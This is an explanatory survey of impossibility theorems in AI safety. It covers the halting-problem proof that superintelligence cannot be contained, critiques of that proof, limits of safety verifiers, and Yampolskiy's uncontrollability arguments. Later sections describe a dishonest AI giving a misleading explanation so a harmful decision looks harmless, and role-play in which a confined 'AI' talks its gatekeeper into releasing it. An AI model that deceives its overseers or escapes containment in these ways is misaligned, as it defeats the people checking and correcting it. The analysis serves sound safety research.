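# Impossibility theorems in AI safety: the main claims and how critics have answered them

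## What an impossibility theorem proves, and the classical results behind the AI claims

An impossibility theorem proves that, under stated assumptions, no method can meet all of a stated set of requirements. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, use such theorems to argue that some of the things people most want to do with a very capable system are impossible. These usually include containing the system (blocking its actions when they would cause harm and allowing them otherwise), verifying that it meets a specification (an exact statement of what it must and must not do), controlling it, and aligning it (getting it to pursue what people actually want). Much of the debate is about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, but several of the proofs also apply to ordinary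 software.

Researchers disagree about how much impossibility theorems imply for AI. Mario Brcic's online list *Impossibility theorems in AI* includes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's claim that humanity cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and stay safely in control of it. Critics answer that the proofs concern arbitrary programs, and that engineers who want a checkable system can build one. Others take each theorem to mean that we must choose which of its conflicting requirements to relax. Many of these arguments rely on a few results about computation and proof from the 1930s to the 1950s, and on the few terms that came with them.

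### Every program, or this program

What an impossibility theorem proves depends on its quantifiers, the words "every", "some" and "no". The classical theorems prove that no method works for every program, which does not imply that no method works for a given program.

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of cases, so a yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable. For example, any given program either eventually stops or never does. Suppose there are two one-line programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". One of them correctly answers whether the given program stops, though nobody may know which.

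Single cases can still be very hard to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether it would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that the machine runs forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a case that is still open. Its program works through the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden action if it meets one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18 or a proof, though mathematicians may yet settle the question.

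Results about "every program" are worst-case results: they show that some instances defeat every method, without showing how common those instances are.

### The halting problem

Most of the AI proofs are modeled on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the standard four-step argument that no program can do this for all programs.

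1. Suppose that a program H exists which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input.
2. Use H to write a new program, Q. Given the code of a program P, Q runs H to get a report on whether P would stop if its input were P's own code.
3. If H reports that P would stop, Q goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, Q stops at once.
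4. Run Q on its own code. If H reports that Q stops, Q loops. If H reports that Q runs forever, Q stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

Q is built from H, so a different checker in the role of H would give a different Q. The proof therefore supplies, for each proposed checker, a program on which that checker fails, though another checker may handle the same program correctly. A checker can also fail by never answering. If H never reports anything about Q, then Q waits forever for the report, and H has failed to give the correct answer, which is "runs forever".

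This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that programmers can write Q, which is possible in any Turing-complete language (one that can carry out any computation that any computer program can, given enough time and memory). The second is that neither Q nor H has a limit on its running time.

Textbooks and papers often credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the argument above in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and that problem translates easily into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified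 credit.

### Questions that watching can settle, and questions it cannot

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in finite time. A property is confirmable ("recursively enumerable" or "semi-decidable" in the technical literature) if some program eventually outputs yes for every case that has it and never for one that lacks it, though the program may run forever on cases that lack it. Halting is not decidable, but it is confirmable, because one can run the program and output yes when it stops. Running forever is not confirmable. If it were, one could decide halting by alternating between a procedure that confirms halting and one that confirms running forever until one of them outputs yes.

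Pérez-Acle points out that this makes the evidence about safety rules lopsided. Seeing a program perform a forbidden action is conclusive evidence of a violation, but no finite stretch of good behaviour shows that the program will never perform it, because the next step may be the bad one. He proves that no other kind of finite evidence can show this for every safe program.

For some rules, such as the rule that a program must eventually answer every request, nothing can confirm either compliance or violation. Showing why requires a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that solving the second would solve the first. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a reduction as a program that translates the input and then calls a solver for the other problem. In an impossibility proof, the translation must go from the problem already known to be unsolvable to the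 new one.

Pérez-Acle uses two translations, both of which start with an arbitrary machine M and an input for it. The first builds a program that ignores whatever request arrives, simulates M on its input, and answers only if M stops. This program leaves requests unanswered exactly when M runs forever, so a procedure that could confirm unresponsiveness could also confirm that M runs forever, which no procedure can do for every M. The second builds a program that, on request number n, simulates M for n steps, loops forever if M has stopped by then, and answers otherwise. This program answers every request exactly when M runs forever, so no procedure can confirm responsiveness either. The best-known proof that no program can detect harm in every other program is also a reduction from the halting problem.

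### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends the undecidability of halting to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written.

The theorem covers "returns zero for every input", which is a behavioural property. It does not cover "contains an if-then-else statement", which is a property of the code's text that a program can decide by reading the file. It also does not cover "stops within a hundred steps", because it concerns a program's results and not its speed. Someone can check that property by running the program for a hundred steps.

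The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program which runs forever without output lacks a given behavioural property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any machine M, we can write a program that first simulates M without output and then behaves exactly like G. If M stops, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never produces output and lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore decide halting.

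In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) stated that no general method can extract any information at all about what a program produces from the program alone. But he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Much of the later dispute over AI concerns this exception. Software developers can choose to write a program for which a special method exists.

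### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that reports whether a system meets a specification. It is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it passes every safe one. A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting every system, or complete by passing every system. But if safety is an undecidable property, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

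No sound verifier can confirm every program that "never performs the forbidden action", even if it can run forever on unsafe programs, because that property is not confirmable. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound verifier misses. The verifier accepts or rejects pieces of evidence. The program contains the verifier's code, searches for evidence of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would act and the verifier would be unsound. So there is none, and the program is safe because it searches forever, but the verifier will never pass it. If the verifier is n bits long, the program's length is n bits plus a constant.

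Nobody would write this program for practical use. Its existence proves that a sound verifier has gaps (infinitely many, by a further short argument), but it doesn't show how many of the programs people want to run would fall into them.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 are about what can be proved in a formal system, which is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference. Any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and no such system can prove its own consistency.

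The halting problem limits what a formal system can prove. A computer can list every proof in such a system. If the system proved every true statement of the form "this program never stops" and no false ones, a computer could confirm that a program never stops by searching the list, which no procedure can do for every such program.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what particular formal systems can prove. Arguments about AI sometimes stretch them into the claim that certain truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls a common misunderstanding. A statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another, such as the system that adds it as an axiom, although that gives nobody a new reason to believe it. The theorems also don't apply to some useful theories. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition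 but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. These theories can express less, but a machine can settle every question that can be stated in them. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second theorem, comes up in arguments about AI systems that modify themselves.

### Five kinds of impossibility

Some impossibility claims about AI do not derive from the theorems of Turing and Gödel. Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed the impossibility results and sorted them into five kinds, according to the mechanism that prevents a method from working.

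| Kind | What blocks the method | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The method would lead to a logical contradiction, often through self-reference | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will cause harm |
| Indistinguishability | Different situations produce the same observations | A person's choices fit many combinations of wants and planning ability, so the choices alone do not reveal the wants |
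| Induction | Conclusions have to reach beyond the observed cases | Averaged evenly over all possible patterns, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than another (the "no free lunch" theorem) |
| Trade-offs | Requirements that are attainable one at a time conflict when combined | An AI system that serves many people cannot satisfy every reasonable condition on combining their aims, much as in Arrow's theorem on voting |
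| Intractability | A method exists but costs too much | A check that is always right about programs with a time limit can take about as long as the limit itself, as Pérez-Acle shows |

Brcic and Yampolskiy mark some results in their table as unproven or not rigorous. They also found that some theorems do not apply widely because they are too specific or have hidden assumptions.

Part of the unevenness comes from how the proofs work. According to *Impossibility theorems in AI*, some use self-reference, as Gödel did, while others define a superintelligent system as strictly more intelligent than people and derive a limit on what people can do with it. Proofs by self-reference are as firm as the halting theorem, under the same assumptions. Arguments from the definition need more care. One of them holds that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter system will do, since anyone who could predict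 every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well. This is persuasive about individual moves, but a spectator can still predict with some confidence that the stronger player will win, and for safety the outcome may be what matters.

### Four questions to put to any such theorem

Brcic's list ends with a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. Lipton treats a proof that no method of a certain type can solve a problem as a reason to look hard at methods of other types. He worries that such proofs are often written without enough care about whether the type includes everything someone might try. Four questions help to find where that care is missing.

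1. Which systems does the theorem cover? The halting theorem and Rice's theorem cover all programs in a Turing-complete language taken together. A single program that engineers wrote with a proof of safety in mind is a different subject.

2. What guarantee does it rule out? The classical results rule out a checker that always answers and is right about every program. They leave room for one that is sound and sometimes declines to answer. Not every retreat from certainty helps, though. Pérez-Acle notes that a randomised checker which was right with probability at least two thirds on every program could be turned into one that is always right, so it cannot exist either. The words "on every program" do the damage, and a checker that is right about most programs is untouched.

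3. What resources does the checker have? In the halting proof the checker may take as long as it likes, provided that it finishes, so faster hardware changes nothing. Results about cost depend entirely on how much time and memory the checker and the checked program may use.

4. What information does the checker have? In Pérez-Acle's theorems it knows the rule exactly and can read all of the code, and it still fails, so what it lacks is a possible computation. An observer who tries to work out a person's wants from their choices lacks evidence, which no amount of computing power will supply. More evidence, or a justified assumption about how people choose, might.

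## The claim that no program can contain a superintelligence

The best-known use of the halting problem in AI safety is a proof that no program can contain a superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), sets out the proof. Their journal article of the same name (2021) has the same theorem but a more careful summary, in which "total containment" is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society made a stronger claim to the public in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, announcing that controlling such a system would be "fundamentally impossible".

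### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case. They suppose that somebody has defined harm to humans exactly and can express perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language. The AI system is a program R, and its input D is the state of the world. Containing it takes two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
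- Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

The function Harm must finish in finite time and give the correct answer for every combination of R and D. The proof that no such function exists is a reduction from the halting problem.

1. Take any Turing machine T (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) and any input I for it.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans, an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
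3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops and the program reaches its second line.
4. Suppose that Harm exists, and apply it to HaltHarm with the pair (T, I) as input. It returns TRUE if T stops on I and FALSE if T runs forever.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which no program can do. So Harm does not exist.

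An exact Control cannot exist either, because anyone could learn the answer to the harm question by watching whether Control allowed the run.

The proof assumes that the checker has R's full code, a complete description of the world and an agreed definition of harm. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on "harm" being vague or the world being hard to describe, although both make the practical problem harder.

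Alfonseca and colleagues add that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation, since the check itself must not hurt anyone. The proof doesn't need this requirement, because it rules out every method of checking. But simulation is the natural method to try, and it fails if T never stops, because the simulation of HaltHarm then never ends. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, described a problem of this kind in the Max Planck Society's announcement. He said an observer would not know whether the containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

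### A worked example: Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and acts only if it finds one. It is HaltHarm with T as that search, which stops only if it succeeds.

A correct answer from Harm would settle the conjecture, since TRUE would mean that a counterexample exists and FALSE would mean that none does. Running the program can only establish TRUE.

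If a mathematician proves Goldbach's conjecture, a checker could clear this program by verifying the proof. That proof would not help with the next program, because, as Pérez-Acle observes, other open conjectures can replace Goldbach's. Any conjecture works if a single checkable counterexample would refute it.

The example also shows how easily a developer can avoid the problem. A developer who wants to search for counterexamples can delete the call to HarmHumans, and a checker can then confirm that the program is safe by reading it. A gatekeeper can also refuse to run the original, and nobody loses anything of value. The problem remains only for a gatekeeper who must give the right answer about the program exactly as written.

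### From every program to a superintelligence

The theorem is about all programs taken together, so Alfonseca and colleagues make a further assumption (Assumption 2) to apply it to a superintelligence. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine, and D must include every input that such a machine can take. The language of R must also contain at least one operation like HarmHumans. They infer that a superintelligence is, for their purposes, at least as broad as the set of all Turing machines, and conclude as a corollary that the containment problem is incomputable.

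The harm question can be undecidable even for one fixed program, if that program accepts arbitrary code as input and acts on the result. HaltHarm is such a program, and only its input changes in the proof. A developer therefore can't avoid the theorem just by pointing out that there is only one superintelligence to check. Critics sometimes underestimate this part of the argument.

But Assumption 2 does not by itself imply the corollary. It requires that R can run any computation and that its language has a harmful operation, but not that R ever calls that operation. Suppose an interpreter runs any Turing machine it receives, stores the result and does nothing else. If its language includes HarmHumans, the interpreter satisfies Assumption 2, yet a checker can certify that it is safe for every input by confirming that its code never calls HarmHumans. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same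 fact in step 3, where running T on I harms nobody.

The corollary follows if R is arbitrary, so that the checker must be right about every program that satisfies the assumption, including those built like HaltHarm. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, grants that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

### Recognising a superintelligence

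Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They derive this from Rice's theorem, which they take to cover any property that some programs have and others lack, including "display superintelligence".

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties of programs. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence is probably not a purely behavioural property, because it depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even with the same answers. Two programs with identical outputs could then differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem would not apply.

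Fox concludes only that the undecidability of intelligence is unproven. A direct reduction may still prove it. A fast program that everyone agrees is superintelligent could be changed so that, given a question n characters long, it first simulates some machine M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the program prints nonsense, and otherwise it answers as before. The simulation adds little delay, and the program answers questions of every length well only if M runs forever. No program can therefore recognise superintelligence in all cases if it means doing well on questions of every length, but if it means passing a fixed set of timed tests, anyone can decide it by running them. Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion about recognising superintelligence thus depends on a definition they don't supply. It also concerns only a test that is right about every program, so people could still recognise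 a particular superintelligence from what it does.

Fox makes a similar objection to the result on containment. On his definition, a contained machine must not reveal dangerous information even in its working memory, where an observer might read it. Two programs with the same output can differ in what they write to memory, so Rice's theorem again doesn't apply. He accepts that the question is undecidable if harm depends only on a program's output, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume. His stricter definition probably makes the question no easier, because whether a machine will ever write a given string in its memory is close to the question that Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

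Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, and cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, acting as a confined AI, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. These experiments are evidence about human gatekeepers and have little bearing on what a program can decide.

### Which rules finite evidence can confirm

Whether a program causes harm is a single yes-or-no question. Pérez-Acle asks separately whether violations and compliance can be confirmed. He credits Alfonseca and colleagues with the construction he uses for safety. His first theorem includes results for prohibitions and for duties to respond. Finite evidence can confirm that a prohibition has been violated but not that it has been complied with, and for a duty to respond it can confirm neither.

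The theorem also covers confidentiality, where finite evidence again can neither confirm nor rule out that a program has the property. A program keeps a secret, in his sense, if it publishes the same sequence of values whether the secret is 0 or 1. The observer sees the values and their order but not their timing, and can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is still running. The proof uses two constructions, each with an arbitrary machine M.

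- To show that compliance is not confirmable, write a program that simulates M and publishes the secret only if M stops. If M runs forever, the program publishes nothing in either case and keeps the secret. Confirming this would confirm that M runs forever.
- To show that violations are not confirmable, write a program that publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates M and publishes 0 only if M stops. If M runs forever, one secret leads to a published 0 and the other to silence, so the program leaks. Confirming the leak would again confirm that M runs forever.

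Pérez-Acle's second theorem states exactly when finite evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category defined by visible behaviour. A finite record is a list of the first few things that a program visibly does on finitely many inputs. A category is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list a set of finite records such that the category consists of exactly the programs whose behaviour begins with one of those records.

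It follows that a finite part of a program's behaviour is enough to place it in a confirmable category, and that further behaviour can't remove it. "Has performed the forbidden action" meets both conditions because a short record establishes it and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never performs the forbidden action" fails because a program that has done nothing so far complies, while another that starts the same way and then performs the action does not. "Answers every request" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

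Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid a program that never visibly does anything. Whichever category that program falls into, a program's membership in it can never be confirmed by watching, because a program that has been silent so far may be about to act. A rule that prohibits an action permits the silent program, while a rule that requires a response forbids it.

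Pérez-Acle draws on this to advise rule-writers who want evidence of compliance to require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. A log can show that the program did so. But the attestation doesn't make the action that follows harmless, and "never harm anyone" cannot be rewritten as this kind of requirement without losing most of its meaning. His forbidden action is also a specified event rather than harm in general, much like HarmHumans for Alfonseca and colleagues.

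### Particular programs and arbitrary subroutines

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) a few weeks after the journal article appeared. Press coverage had presented the result as showing that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER pointed out that if this were true, it would be a reason to take resources away from formal verification, the field that tries to prove mathematically that software meets its specification.

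CSER's first argument is that developers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers routinely reason about far larger programs, and formal verification researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

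The comparison is sound, but we can infer little from the proof of one theorem about how hard the next will be to prove. CSER also holds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle's simulations give this some support, since the obstruction was rare in random programs. But neither random programs nor the hand-written programs that engineers reason about are trained AI systems.

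The first argument is also incomplete, because a particular program can accept arbitrary code. CSER recognises this and adds a second argument, that engineers could build a capable AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran programs indiscriminately could hardly be called superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that such a person could carry out any program by hand but chooses what to do for reasons, so being able to run any program does not make someone unpredictable in principle.

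Today's AI agents are a good test of this reply, because many of them run code that nobody has chosen in advance. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general computing device. Each step of the language model is a bounded computation, but the device can run any program. They define an agent called a relay, which has the device run a harmless program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. The relay is unsafe exactly when p finishes. For a suitable p, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the relay will reach q, even though the agent never changes.

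The relay is HaltHarm rebuilt from the parts of a modern agent, and it confirms that fixing the program is not enough. Franco and Gershenson also claim that any agent inherits the halting problem of its tools, which is more than the construction proves. An agent that has the same tools but never requests a dangerous program is safe, and for some agents a developer could prove this. Their result does show that CSER's reply has to depend mainly on its second argument, that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. That option remains open in principle, but the builders of the agents Franco and Gershenson describe have not taken it. Those agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct human supervision.

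### Could a restricted system do the work?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to restrict the system. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that it can't work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

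Using a Turing-complete language is little evidence that a program can't be checked, since programmers write almost all ordinary software in such languages, including programs that are trivial to check. The size of the input matters more, because nobody can test a system on every possible state of the world. But a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for the interpreter that never calls HarmHumans.

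Their best point is that planning the response to an epidemic is much harder than scheduling trains, and CSER's examples include nothing like it. But this is a claim about what "available formal verification techniques" can handle, and better techniques could make it false. The halting theorem can't support the claim, because the theorem applies equally to programs for scheduling trains and programs for stopping epidemics. Settling the matter would require either building a system that does such work and proving something useful about its safety, or showing that the work itself requires running unchecked code and acting on the result.

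Alfonseca and colleagues are also pessimistic because even very small Turing machines are hard to analyse, and they reason that a superintelligence must be harder still. Their example is the busy beaver, the Turing machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but no one had managed to prove that about 40 other machines run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

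A program's size alone doesn't make it impossible to analyse. The search for five-state busy beavers has to cover every five-state machine, including those that are hardest to analyse. Software engineers can instead choose, among the many programs that would do a job, one that they can analyse. A verified operating system is far larger than a five-state machine, yet it has been proved to meet its specification. The busy beaver example is more worrying for systems that nobody designed to be analysed. CSER rejects the claim that predicting an AI system is impossible in principle, but it expects complex systems to have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

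Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that nobody can prove that launching an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people are confident, for all practical purposes, that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the theorem applies equally to the phone, so the reason must be what a superintelligence could do and how little people would understand it.

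### Exact control and cautious control

Alfonseca and colleagues make a concession in the journal article that is not in the preprint. They compare containment to other incomputable problems of practical importance, such as checking source code, where researchers have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. They write that the best case would be "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

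Allowing a harmful run and blocking a harmless one are errors with very different consequences. The theorem shows that a checker that always answers can't avoid both errors, but it can still avoid the first. For example, Control could allow a program only if it comes with a checkable proof that the program never calls HarmHumans, and block everything else. Checking a proof takes finite time, so Control would always give an answer. If the proof system is sound, Control would never allow harm as the theorem defines it. It would, however, block the Goldbach program until somebody proved the conjecture.

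Alfonseca and colleagues do not count this cautious Control as containment, because it also blocks some harmless runs. If blocking harmless runs were always acceptable, containment would be easy. One could shut the system in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and never let it communicate. They mention this option but object that it would give up the enormous benefits of a superintelligence.

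Some checkers fall between the cage and exact control, allowing some safe programs and blocking others. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can work whenever a checkable list contains every program it must allow and none that it must block. He also cites work by Melo and colleagues on restricted architectures for which exact evaluation is possible. How useful a cautious checker would be depends on whether it allows programs that can do the work people want from a superintelligence.

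## The wider claim that AI more capable than people cannot be controlled

Containment is only one way to control an AI system. In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that any kind of control over a superintelligence would require people to give up either their safety or their authority. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a program as simple as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

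Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety does not exist where a mistake could end humanity, so control has to work with 100% certainty. He concludes in the abstract of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". At the end of the preprint, he goes further and writes that a controlled superintelligence cannot, by definition, exist. His arguments support the first statement much better than the second.

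### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What people lose, according to Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Safety, because the car takes orders almost literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Some safety and some authority |
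| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | Some safety and some authority |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good | All authority, and safety too if the car's values differ from the passenger's |

The argument behind the table doesn't depend on computability. If people have the final say, some of them will give foolish or malicious orders. If the system can overrule bad orders, it has the final say, and people depend on its judgement even when it treats them well. Yampolskiy compares people in this second case to babies, who are much better off with their more capable parents than without them but are not in charge.

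This conflict is real, and better code can't remove it. But it makes control impossible only if people insist on both complete safety and complete authority. Yampolskiy describes a middle position in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and he says such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He gives no separate proof about implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises between the other two.

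Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. The AI would serve their wishes against ours, and they might even decide that it would be better if humans did not exist. He reasons that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. This step is weak, because a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful by knowing more medicine. Without that step, the argument shows that delegation could go badly, but not that it must.

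### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's only formal argument about control itself concerns explicit control. It resembles the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's use of self-reference.

1. Suppose that an AI is under perfect explicit control, so that it carries out every order it receives.
2. Give it the order "Disobey!"
3. If it obeys, it must disobey an order, so it is not under control.
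4. If it disobeys, it has failed to carry out an order, so again it is not under control.

No AI can carry out every order, because some orders turn obedience into disobedience. Yampolskiy distinguishes these from an order like "draw a four-sided triangle", which nobody can carry out but which does not create this contradiction.

The proof is valid, but it defines control as obeying every order that anyone can put into words. Much simpler orders also make that impossible, such as "stop" and "don't stop" given together. Engineers normally ask for something narrower, such as a machine that accepts a fixed list of orders, has a rule about which one takes priority, and rejects everything else as an error. A car that always stops when the passenger says "stop" and ignores "Disobey!" would not meet Yampolskiy's definition, but it would still give its passengers all the control they wanted.

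A year later, Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper that reached a similar verdict. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". They note that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control explicitly, including a human being, and even to an agent's control over itself. They call this counter-intuitive and want a better definition of control that at least settles whether an agent can control itself. They leave open whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible.

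In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws a broader conclusion from the paradox, arguing that it reveals a flaw in the structure of explicit control and makes absolute containment theoretically impossible. One contradictory order is weak support for that, since a system could still obey every order that has a consistent meaning. In practice, Haider more moderately advises giving up on perfect control and using the resources to detect and correct unexpected behaviour.

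Control can also be a matter of degree. *Position* (2026), which treats controllability as a separate goal from alignment, proposes that evaluators measure whether authorized people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system. A system that failed these tests would be dangerous regardless of the paradox, but a system could pass them all without being able to obey the command "Disobey!"

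### Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

More generally, Yampolskiy sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. He argues that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. People would then need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end.

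He supports this with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, a result in control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems). He takes the theorem to mean that a controller needs a model of whatever it controls, and he argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem is about the simplest of the optimal controllers, and that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without a detailed model of the air. The theorem leaves open whether people could find a similarly crude control for a superintelligence.

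Yampolskiy also answers the objection that engineers can choose which AI to build, and so need not deal with arbitrary programs. He accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. In 2020 a leading machine learning conference could attract more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there drew up to 100, or about 1%. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance that the first general AI would be designed for safety from the start would be at most about 9%.

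This calculation treats the builders of the first general AI as a random draw from conference attendees, which is a crude way to estimate who will build it and how. Yampolskiy could still be right that developers will build systems they can't check, but his claim would then be a forecast about developers and their incentives rather than an impossibility result.

Yampolskiy quotes several researchers who are more optimistic. Tobias Baumann put the probability of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of others. He argued that designers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals, and that only one approach has to work. Paul Christiano thought that the failure to solve alignment so far was only weak evidence that it was impossible. Yampolskiy answers that these are opinions, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the problem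 can be solved. The lack of such a proof is a good reason to be careful about building a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a safe one is impossible.

### Unpredictable, unexplainable, incomprehensible, unverifiable

Yampolskiy supports the thesis with four claims about what people can know of a superintelligence. Each rules out a perfect form of knowledge and depends on how he defines that knowledge.

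**Unpredictability.** People cannot precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its goals. The proof uses the argument about the stronger chess player, whose every move only an equally strong player could predict. Brcic and Yampolskiy object that the proof relies on a definition of superhuman intelligence that nobody has spelled out, and that it still allows imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful. People can also predict limits on what a system will do without predicting its decisions. For example, someone who knows that a computer has no network connection can predict that it won't send an email, however clever its program is.

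Unexplainability is the claim that, for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and understandable to people. The argument assumes that an explanation is a proof, so that Gödel's limits on proof also apply to explanation. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the claim as unproven for this reason. People often want much less from an explanation. For example, a doctor who asks why a system flagged a scan may only need to know which part of the image mattered.

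Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof for another argument, which does not treat explanations as proofs. Any explanation short of a complete record of the computation simplifies what happened, and several simplifications will fit the same decision. A dishonest system can therefore make a harmful decision and choose an explanation that makes it look harmless. The better the system can model the person checking the explanation, the more it can gain this way. This worry is more practical than the original claim because it applies to the simplified explanations people actually use. The argument assumes that the system is trying to deceive and that the person checking has no independent evidence about how the decision was made.

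**Incomprehensibility** is the claim that, for some decisions, no person could completely understand a fully accurate explanation. The argument for it assumes that understanding an explanation means checking a proof. Yampolskiy also reasons that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so some minds have too many states for any person to understand fully. This is true if full understanding means keeping track of every state separately. But people understand how a counter works no matter how many digits it has, because they know the rule that takes it from one number to the next. Whether people could understand a superintelligence therefore depends on whether it would have rules they could grasp, and we cannot learn that by counting its states.

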